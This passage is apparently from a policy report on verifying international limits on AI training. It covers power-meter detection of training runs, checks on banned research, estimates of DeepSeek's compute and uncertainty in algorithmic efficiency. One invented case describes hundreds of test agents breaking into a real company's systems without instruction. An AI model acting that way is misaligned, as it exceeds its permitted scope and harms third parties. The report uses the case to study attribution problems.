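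These limits matter because a site can be hard to find and still large enough to break the agreement. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in nine or ten months, and 100 would need about eight years. Under the example agreement, analysts are therefore most likely to make errors about sites of roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, because the buildings look ordinary but a violation is still practical.

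### Training or serving

At a declared data centre, the analyst knows where the chips are. She might also have a meter on the site's power supply that the operator doesn't control. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether such a meter could reveal a training run at a site whose operator claims to be serving customers.

Their method depends on the regular rhythm of training. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate in step, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power drops by around 30% during each exchange. Serving customers usually has no steady rhythm, because their requests arrive irregularly and need different amounts of work.

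The beat of a real training run drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and a single overheating chip can slow down all the others. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady beat but only 23% when the beat wandered substantially. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

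1. Divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. Measure how strong each frequency is in each frame, compared with the others.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies while changing as little as possible from one frame to the next.
4. Report training if the path's score is higher than 99% of the scores from simulated compliant sites.

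By design, this gives a false alarm in 1% of compliant five-minute windows. It detected every simulated training run under moderate drift and 96% under extreme drift. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

At a rate of one false alarm per 100 windows, a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. If the errors were independent, the site would have only a 6% chance of a day without one. The 1,000 declared sites in the example agreement would together produce about 2,900 false alarms a day.

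Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the windows in a *sequential test*, which keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at 1. After each window, the test multiplies the total by 1/(2√p), where p is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated compliant windows that scored at least as high. A window with a middling score has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.71. A window whose score only 1% of compliant windows would reach multiplies it by 5. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000.

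At a compliant site the multiplier averages 1, so the total behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. The test's false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 0.1%, however long monitors watch and whenever they stop. An undisguised training run would pass 1,000 quickly, since five windows in a row with a multiplier of 5 bring the total to 3,125 in 25 minutes.

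In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms. That rate, 0.15%, is close enough to the theoretical 0.1% that chance could explain the difference. If monitors restarted the test each day at all 1,000 declared sites, they would expect about one false alarm a day instead of 2,900.

Kimpson and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026 that measured power closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables that power a single chip and sampled about a million times faster than a typical facility meter. They distinguished training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that the chip reports once a second, including its power and memory use, and identified training with 98.2% accuracy.

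These percentages are not directly comparable with the 96% for the facility meter. *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right, so it depends on how often each activity occurs in the test. At a site that trained 1% of the time, a sensor that always reported "serving" would be 99% accurate but would never detect training. For the more detailed measurements, the operator would also have to let monitors attach probes to individual chips or convince them that the chips' own readings are genuine. A facility meter gives coarser data but needs less access, which also makes it less useful for spying.

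Deliberate concealment can lower detection with all three methods, as it can for data centres that look like ordinary buildings.

The facility-meter results come entirely from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements of data-centre power. They built their own model of serving and have not checked it against real sites. The false-alarm rate depends on how real serving behaves, so it is less certain than the detection rate.

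### False alarms that repeat

The sequential test reduces false alarms caused by chance, because a window that looks like training by accident is usually followed by many that don't, and the running total falls again. But at some compliant sites, a certain job could look like training every time it runs.

Batch serving is the clearest example. A company may leave a model running overnight to summarise millions of documents, with no customers waiting for answers. The chips can then repeat the same cycle of calculation and data transfer for hours, much as they do in training. Kimpson and colleagues mention other possibilities: servers that only process incoming prompts, bulk tests of finished models, and scientific software that happens to repeat at a similar speed. The chips' power controls can also produce a rhythm. The researchers saw this on a single chip, though they expect it to be weaker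 relative to a real training signal when thousands of chips run together.

If batch serving made every window look like the most training-like 1% of compliant windows, the sequential test would wrongly flag the site after 25 minutes, and again the next night. The test's guarantee of one false alarm in 1,000 would not hold, because this site does not behave like the simulated sites used to calibrate the test. If 20 of the 1,000 declared sites ran such jobs, they would add 20 false alarms a night to the one that monitors expect from chance.

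Repeated false alarms are also more persuasive than random ones. An analyst who sees the same site flagged for 30 nights may treat each night as new evidence and become practically certain of a violation, even if batch serving sets off the meter as reliably as training does. In that case, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1 after the first night and still 1 after 30. More nights can rule out chance, but distinguishing training from batch serving requires a different kind of evidence, such as the operator's job records or a visit.

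Finding the innocent explanation creates the opposite risk, that the analyst will miss a real training run at the same site. Once she knows that the site runs batch jobs every night, she will probably stop paying attention to its alarms.

Even when the method correctly detects training, that training may not violate the agreement. The example agreement permits any run below 10^25 FLOP, and a permitted run has the same beat as a prohibited one. The method coped with several small background training jobs at the simulated sites, which together used about a tenth of the peak power, but a larger permitted run would set off the alarm for as long as it lasted. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also find permitted runs, and that determining a run's size requires other measurements. The meter would therefore be most useful at sites that declare no substantial training.

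### Permitted or banned research

A limit on training runs may not be enough to stop AI progress, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would therefore also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check that everyone was complying.

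Experiments can use very little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from China. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents or, measured by total computation, with around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days, and that total is a ten-thousandth of the limit in the example agreement.

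About half of the innovations Barnett studied would fit within the draft agreement's exemptions, which cover clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents and training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Lowering these limits would not help much, because clusters of this size are effectively undetectable according to Scher, who knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

However, a promising result on eight chips may not carry over to a large model. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. A secret programme might accumulate dozens of ideas without knowing which would improve a large model, and larger tests would be easier to detect. Nobody outside the companies knows how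 much this would slow research, and Scher notes that the importance of compute as a bottleneck is not publicly established.

Inspectors with full access to a laboratory could see every experiment and still disagree about which ones the agreement bans. Under the draft agreement, a company such as OpenAI could keep serving its existing models but could not do research to make more capable ones. Its engineers would still want to make serving cheaper, and a faster way to do the underlying arithmetic might make training cheaper too. An experiment on a small model could be a student's exercise, a safety test or the first trial of a new training method. The chips, power and time used could be identical in all three cases, which makes this the part of AI development most like the fermenter.

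Scher deliberately leaves open where the line between permitted and banned work should be. He suggests paying most attention to "high-risk" organisations and people, partly because their legitimate work resembles the banned work. This is a sensible way to direct inspectors, but it sends them to the places where false alarms are most likely.

Only five of the 28 verification measures in his catalogue involve checking what declared chips are doing. Most of the others concern people, documents and code. One is an AI reviewer that would read a laboratory's code and report, for example, that a program contains a new training algorithm, while keeping the rest of the code secret. This addresses Daley's worry about spying. But the reviewer would have to recognise what the code is for, and Scher warns that someone could trick it or that it might be bad at the job. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000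 harmless changes to a company's code in a month, human inspectors would have 100 false alarms to investigate.

A research ban could still have a large effect without reliable verification, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A foreign analyst might struggle to tell the two ends of that tenfold range apart, so a government could greatly overestimate or underestimate how much banned research its rival was doing.

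Scher estimates that the number of researchers to watch is limited, perhaps to tens of thousands, with a wide margin of error. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. These systems are harder to detect than human researchers because anyone with a copy can run more of them, although monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

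### Ordered or unordered acts

AI *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to decide whether a breach was deliberate, the last of the analyst's four steps. Unlike a missile, an agent can do something that no human told it to do, and from outside the result may look like a planned operation.

An invented case shows how hard it could be to tell permitted work from prohibited work. On a Monday, a company that stores valuable data discloses that someone has broken into its systems. That Friday, an AI developer discovers that its own agents did it. The developer had been testing how well several hundred agents could break into computers, and they had attacked a real company without being told to.

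An outside analyst who took up the case on the Tuesday would have to explain a large, coordinated break-in. She would probably consider criminals, a foreign intelligence service and perhaps a commercial rival. Test agents acting without orders would be low on her list, if there at all, because the other explanations are much more familiar. If she then traced the attack to the developer's computers, she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the developer had ordered it or that someone had taken over its systems.

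Coordination in particular would mislead a foreign analyst. When several hundred people break into a company together, somebody has almost certainly organised them, so their coordination is strong evidence of an order. Coordination among AI agents is weaker evidence, because many copies of one model working on the same task may try the same things without instructions from anyone. The developer could search its own records for any instructions it gave the agents, but the analyst would normally see only what the agents did.

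The delay would also make denials harder to interpret. Suppose the victim is Chinese and the developer American, and Beijing asks Washington on the Wednesday whether an American organisation was responsible. US officials could check with the developer and honestly answer that they knew of no involvement. Two days later that answer would turn out to be wrong, and a suspicious analyst in Beijing would struggle to tell an honest mistake from a lie the Americans could no longer maintain.

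Under the example agreement, AI agents would find it difficult to carry out a prohibited training run by accident, because they would need something like 10,000 H100s for a month and people would notice that the chips were busy. Banned research is a more likely problem. An agent with eight chips, told to make a product cheaper, could try out a new training method over a long weekend, and its code might look exactly like the code from a secret government project. The agreement could make states responsible for whatever their companies' agents do, so that an analyst could establish a breach without proving that anyone ordered it. Her government would still have to decide whether the breach was an accident or part of a plan to cheat, and it might have to respond before the company itself knew the answer.

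## Inferring a training run that no outsider saw

To find out how large a training run was, an analyst could ask the developer for its logs, which record how many chips the run used, for how long and on what data. A government that is keeping the agreement might still refuse to hand them over, because they would also show a rival how its companies build their best models.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict between transparency and security helps explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, each state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but what it sees may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no amount of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they will not reach an agreement. The conflict is worst when states can't see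 enough from outside and when permitted and prohibited work happen in the same building, and both can be true of AI data centres.

Even summary data can reveal a lot. Daley points out that reports on total chip use over time could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might extract from stored data years later, with better tools. He wants monitors to prove that they can find out whether a state is complying without learning anything else. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that their methods would work against a state. Until someone shows that they do, analysts will often have to estimate the size of a training run from outside.

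### Two routes to the size of a run

An analyst who knows about the hardware can multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

An analyst who knows about the model can use a different formula:

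training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the numbers that make up the model, and a *token* is a word or part of a word in the text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations, which makes six. (Analysts can also work backwards from what a finished model can do, but better training methods make that unreliable.)

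The Chinese company DeepSeek published the inputs to both formulas when it released DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. The chip-hours come to about 10^10 chip-seconds, so at a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster could have performed about 10^25 FLOP. If the chips achieved a third of their peak speed, the run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

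Estimating the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data gives the same answer. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the utilisation of one third is an assumption. In effect, the analyst uses the second formula to work out the utilisation and checks only that the result is believable. This check would still expose a crude lie, such as DeepSeek reporting a tenth of its real chip-hours, because the two routes would then agree only if the chips had run faster than their peak speed. But a developer that understated both the hours and the tokens would pass. DeepSeek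 published the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the hours and the tokens.

Without the developer's help, an analyst could easily misapply either formula. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers assumed so far, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of the work. An analyst who knew the chip-hours but assumed the 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation would get 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the better estimate. One who used all 671 billion parameters in the second formula would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the cap in the example agreement, so the analyst would mistake a permitted run for a violation.

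### A run, a fleet and a programme

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems in steps before answering. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day. Despite the figures DeepSeek had published, many people doubted that a company could have built such models with about 2,000 chips.

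Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. He said the company could not talk about the chips because US export controls banned their sale to China. Like Wang, Elon Musk had money at stake, since his company xAI competed with DeepSeek. He replied "Obviously" to Wang's claim, Fortune (2025) reported.

Four days later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave a more careful estimate in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, but warned that these were not all H100s. About 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the firm's breakdown also included 30,000 H20s, a slower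 chip that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. An H20 has about 15% of the computing speed of an H100, so all the chips together would come to roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents, about half of what Wang's figure implied.

DeepSeek's figure and the SemiAnalysis figure could both be right. DeepSeek reported the number of chips it used for one training run, while Patel and colleagues estimated all the chips available to DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The two companies shared these chips, which were in several locations, and used them for financial trading, research, training and serving models. The V3 run would have needed only 4% of them. An analyst who believed the figure of 50,000 H100s and assumed that all of them were used for V3 throughout its 57 days would have estimated the run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

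The argument over money involved a similar mistake. DeepSeek calculated its figure of $5.576 million by multiplying the training run's chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said in its report that this left out earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues objected that DeepSeek had spent far more, and estimated the cost of its servers alone at about $1.6 billion. They were right about the cost of the whole programme, but DeepSeek had claimed only to give the cost of the run.

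Which number matters depends on the rule. Under the example agreement, whether there was a violation depends on the size of the run. Under the export controls, the important question was whether DeepSeek had obtained any banned chips, even if it never trained a model on them. A fleet with 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in about a month, so its size is a reason for vigilance, but it doesn't show that anyone started one.

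### What later evidence settled

The best early evidence about the chips came from DeepSeek's engineering. The analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of the company's methods were designed to get around slow connections between chips, the H800's main weakness. CSIS considers this strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s and that a model like V3 can be trained on them alone. But it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also had H100s.

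US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the US export ban, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek said it had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s. It also admitted for the first time that it owned some A100s, an older chip, and had used them to prepare for R1. CTV News carried both reports.

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. Anyone who took $294,000 as the cost of the whole model would have counted only about 5% of the total. The cost of the last stage is also uncertain. At $2 per chip-hour, 80 hours on 512 chips would cost only about $82,000, so the $294,000 probably covers other work too.

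In January, DeepSeek did not disclose how much compute it had used for R1. Patel and colleagues wrote that the omission was deliberate, because the number would show that DeepSeek had more chips than it suggested. The numbers DeepSeek eventually published were small. They might be incomplete, since R1 also needed artificially generated training data, but the omission was poor evidence that DeepSeek had more chips.

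In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, cited Nvidia records from 2024 about the technical help the company had given DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Nvidia credited the results on the H800 to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". DeepSeek had used almost exactly the same phrase in its technical report, so at least part of the Nvidia material may repeat DeepSeek's own account rather than independently confirm it.

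A month later a senior US official made a different accusation, that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official may have had good secret evidence. But an outsider who found no such signs in the model could not count their absence as much evidence in DeepSeek's favour, because the official had predicted they would be missing even if the accusation was true.

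None of these later claims contradicts the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported for V3. The number of H100s it owned is still disputed.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose a developer publishes nothing, and an analyst has to estimate each quantity herself. She might arrive at the following figures, which are invented but resemble those in the DeepSeek case.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Error factor | Likely range |
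|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 10,000 H100s | 2 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Share of the fleet used for the run | 20% | 3 | 7% to 60% |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.5 | 27% to 60% |
| Duration | 58 days | 2 | 29 to 116 days |

The error factors represent one standard deviation, so each quantity has about a 68% chance of being within its range. Multiplying the best estimates by the H100's peak speed gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the cap of 10^25.

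Multiplying the four error factors gives 18, but that would overstate the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The correct method is to take the logarithm of each factor, square it, add the squares and take the square root:

√[(ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 1.53

Converting back from logarithms gives a combined factor of about 4.6, so the run has a 68% chance of being between 9 × 10^23 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The cap is 2.5 times the best estimate, or only 0.6 standard deviations above it on the logarithmic scale. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, there is about a 27% chance that the run broke the agreement.

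The same uncertainty applies on the other side of the cap. If her best estimate were 2.5 × 10^25, there would be a 27% chance that the developer had complied. An analyst who always went by her best estimate would clear every case like the first and report a violation in every case like the second. About 27% of the cases she cleared would be missed violations, and about 27% of those she reported would be false alarms. (These figures take no account of the base rate. If violations are rare, both runs are less likely to have been violations.)

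Counting chips more accurately would hardly help. If she knew exactly how many chips the developer owned, the chance of a violation in the first case would fall only from 27% to 25%. If she knew exactly what share of them the run used, the chance would fall to 19%. That share causes about half of the total uncertainty, and people overlooked it when they treated DeepSeek's fleet as if all of it had been used for one run.

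The errors may not be independent either. An analyst who distrusts a country may overestimate the fleet, the share and the duration together. If all four errors always went in the same direction, the combined factor would be 18, and the chance of a violation would be 38%.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI has the most fully documented public method for estimating the computing power of a site from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers do this when they have no direct information about the chips:

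1. Identify the type of cooling equipment in a satellite image, and count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a statistical relationship based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. Subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, to find the power of the computers.
4. Guess which chips the owner was installing at the time, and divide the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment would need.

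At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 metres across. From this they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Judging by product specifications, such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But they had adjusted their model to fit those same figures, so it might do worse at new sites. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

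Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size. A mistake that doubled the estimated power of an ordinary site might go unnoticed. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious outdoor fans.

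An error within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases corresponds to a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.3, much smaller than the factor of 2 in the invented example. But this error is only for power, and guessing the wrong type of chip would add to it. Even if the whole chip count were that accurate, the chance of a violation in the example would still be about 25%, because no one can tell from cooling equipment what share of the chips were used for one run.

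Data centres also don't use all of their power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they draw 60% to 80% of it on average. A site's owner may not be its user, because AI companies rent much of their compute, and they often keep secret which sites they use and how much of each. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but a developer's total doesn't show the size of its largest run.

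In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it was difficult to work out the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that the chips are invisible but defends images as an independent check on what companies announce. Its case studies of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates found that announcements did not always match the visible construction. An analyst would have to interpret such a mismatch carefully, since a construction delay can look much like a false declaration.

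### Chips without a known owner

Another approach is to start with all the AI chips ever sold and subtract those with known owners. Epoch AI's total is 20.2 million, measured in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. It traced 15.7 million of these to named companies, which leaves 4.5 million. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 1.12 million of the remainder belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

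Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these chips too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million H100s in one place could reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

The missing million is poor evidence of a hidden cluster, because an accounting error could easily produce a gap of that size. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some chips owned by the American company Oracle from its "Other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents to that category, or 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

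Delays can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips as sold when the manufacturer delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. During that time, an analyst comparing sales with working sites would find chips missing, even if everyone was honest.

Some chips do disappear. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations accounted for nearly 300,000. The researchers assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the chips diverted from legal trade, with a central estimate of 25%, partly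 by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Smuggled chips need not end up at a secret training site. Much of the trade passes through dozens of dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer might put them in an ordinary data centre and use them to serve customers. That would be evidence of a breach of American export controls, but not of a breach of a limit on training runs.

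The most suspicious case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of 50,000 chips warrants an investigation, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them went to China.

Estimates of a country's total compute are too imprecise to show whether a prohibited training run took place. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including compute rented abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, and 10,000 would be enough to complete a prohibited run in a month.

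Analysts should expect to find unaccounted chips whether or not anyone has hidden a cluster, so finding them is weak evidence of one, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The evidence could be stronger if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend. A gap in a reliable register would have fewer innocent explanations than a gap in an estimate based on sales figures.

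### Large runs as industrial events

These difficulties may make a secret run seem easier than it would be. Daley defends training compute as a useful thing to monitor because a large run is a "reasonably visible industrial event". It needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. An analyst might need to notice only the purchases, the electricity, the cooling or the staff to start an investigation, so a developer would have to hide all of them at once.

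Independent sources can also make an estimate more accurate. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including published reports and estimates based on the site's cooling equipment and chips. The sources' figures for each building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, which is narrow for such different methods.

Combining estimates of a run's size helps less when they share a source of error. Suppose the analyst in the example had four estimates of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each with the same error factor of 4.6. If their errors were all independent, averaging them would reduce her estimated chance of a violation from 27% to about 12%. If all four relied on the same guess about the share of the fleet used, it would fall only to about 23%. Satellite images, electricity bills and sales records can all help her count the chips, but to find out what the chips were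 doing, she needs other evidence, such as readings from a meter that can detect the rhythm of training or testimony from an employee who worked on the run.

Daley's argument is strongest when the limit is high. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the cap in the example agreement. At the rate assumed earlier, a run of that size would take a million H100s 29 days, and Epoch AI lists only two data centres with that much capacity. A state could spread the run over several sites or take longer, but it would still need a very large number of chips.

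A run just above 10^25 FLOP would be much less conspicuous. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s probably drew about 2 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellite images start to be reliable. At the pace of the V3 run, the same cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than six months.

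## How fast technical change misleads analysts

An analyst who can't count the chips used in a training run can still test the resulting model. Larger runs generally produce more capable models, so a very capable model suggests a large run. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and nobody knows precisely how quickly. An analyst who misjudges the pace may wrongly accuse a state of a violation or miss a real one.

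### Inferring compute from capability

Suppose a state that has signed the example agreement releases a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP to train a year earlier. The agreement bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, so the analyst must judge whether a run a tenth as large could now match that capability. That depends on *algorithmic efficiency*, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

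| Efficiency gain in a year | Compute now needed | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Violation |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Violation |
| 10 times | 10^25 FLOP | Exactly at the cap |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Compliance |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Compliance |

The judgment changes at a rate of 10 times a year, and published estimates fall on both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which would make the model evidence of a violation. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper, Barnett (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. Two analysts could each rely on a respectable source and disagree about whether the state had cheated.

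### Why the estimates disagree

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two tests of predicting text. They fitted a formula that separates the benefit of more compute from that of newer methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

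This estimate covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out *post-training*, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author helped make the estimate, now calls that assumption clearly false. With updated data, the interval widens to 1.5 to 64 times a year, so even this study no longer rules out the tenfold gain that would clear the state in the example.

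*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 figure with two others of similar size: a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold figure that researchers derived from prices. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because one is a guess and the other two measure different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

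capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the gain was e^1.77, or about six times.

The weak point is k, because measuring it requires models of different sizes that a developer built in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues had only 12 such models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies an annual gain by a factor of five, the second a factor of four and the third a factor of 20. The state in the example would therefore be judged in violation using either of the first two estimates, but compliant using the third. The researchers distrusted the third result but found no strong reason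 to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimates are for *catch-up*, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a dozen levels of capability and, for each, drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so he did not take either figure literally. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

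Catch-up can be faster because followers already know the capability is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs. Scher's figures also include some gains from post-training. A critic replied under the post that the figures were too high, partly because developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests. But the critic still forecast a 13-fold fall in the compute needed for one capability level over the following year.

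The most relevant estimates in the example are those for catch-up, because someone else had reached the capability a year earlier. These estimates are also the least precise, and they tend to favour a finding of compliance. A model that surpassed all earlier ones would be harder to judge, because there would be no earlier training run to compare it with.

After reviewing this evidence, Epoch AI made a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. On that guess, the chance that a permitted run could have produced the model is about one half. If a violator could certainly have built it, the likelihood ratio is 2, so an analyst who had thought a violation 4% likely should raise that to about 8%, not 50%. An analyst who took the original 2024 interval literally would think a compliant run almost impossible and treat the model as near proof of cheating.

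Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer methods at different scales in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. Because both changes help more in larger runs, a rate measured at one scale may be wrong at another.

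Prices are an even worse guide. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), partly because hardware became cheaper and developers trained models to be cheap to run. An analyst who mistook the 900-fold figure for the rate of efficiency gains would estimate that the run in the example used about 10^23 FLOP, and would judge almost anyone compliant.

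### Other innocent explanations

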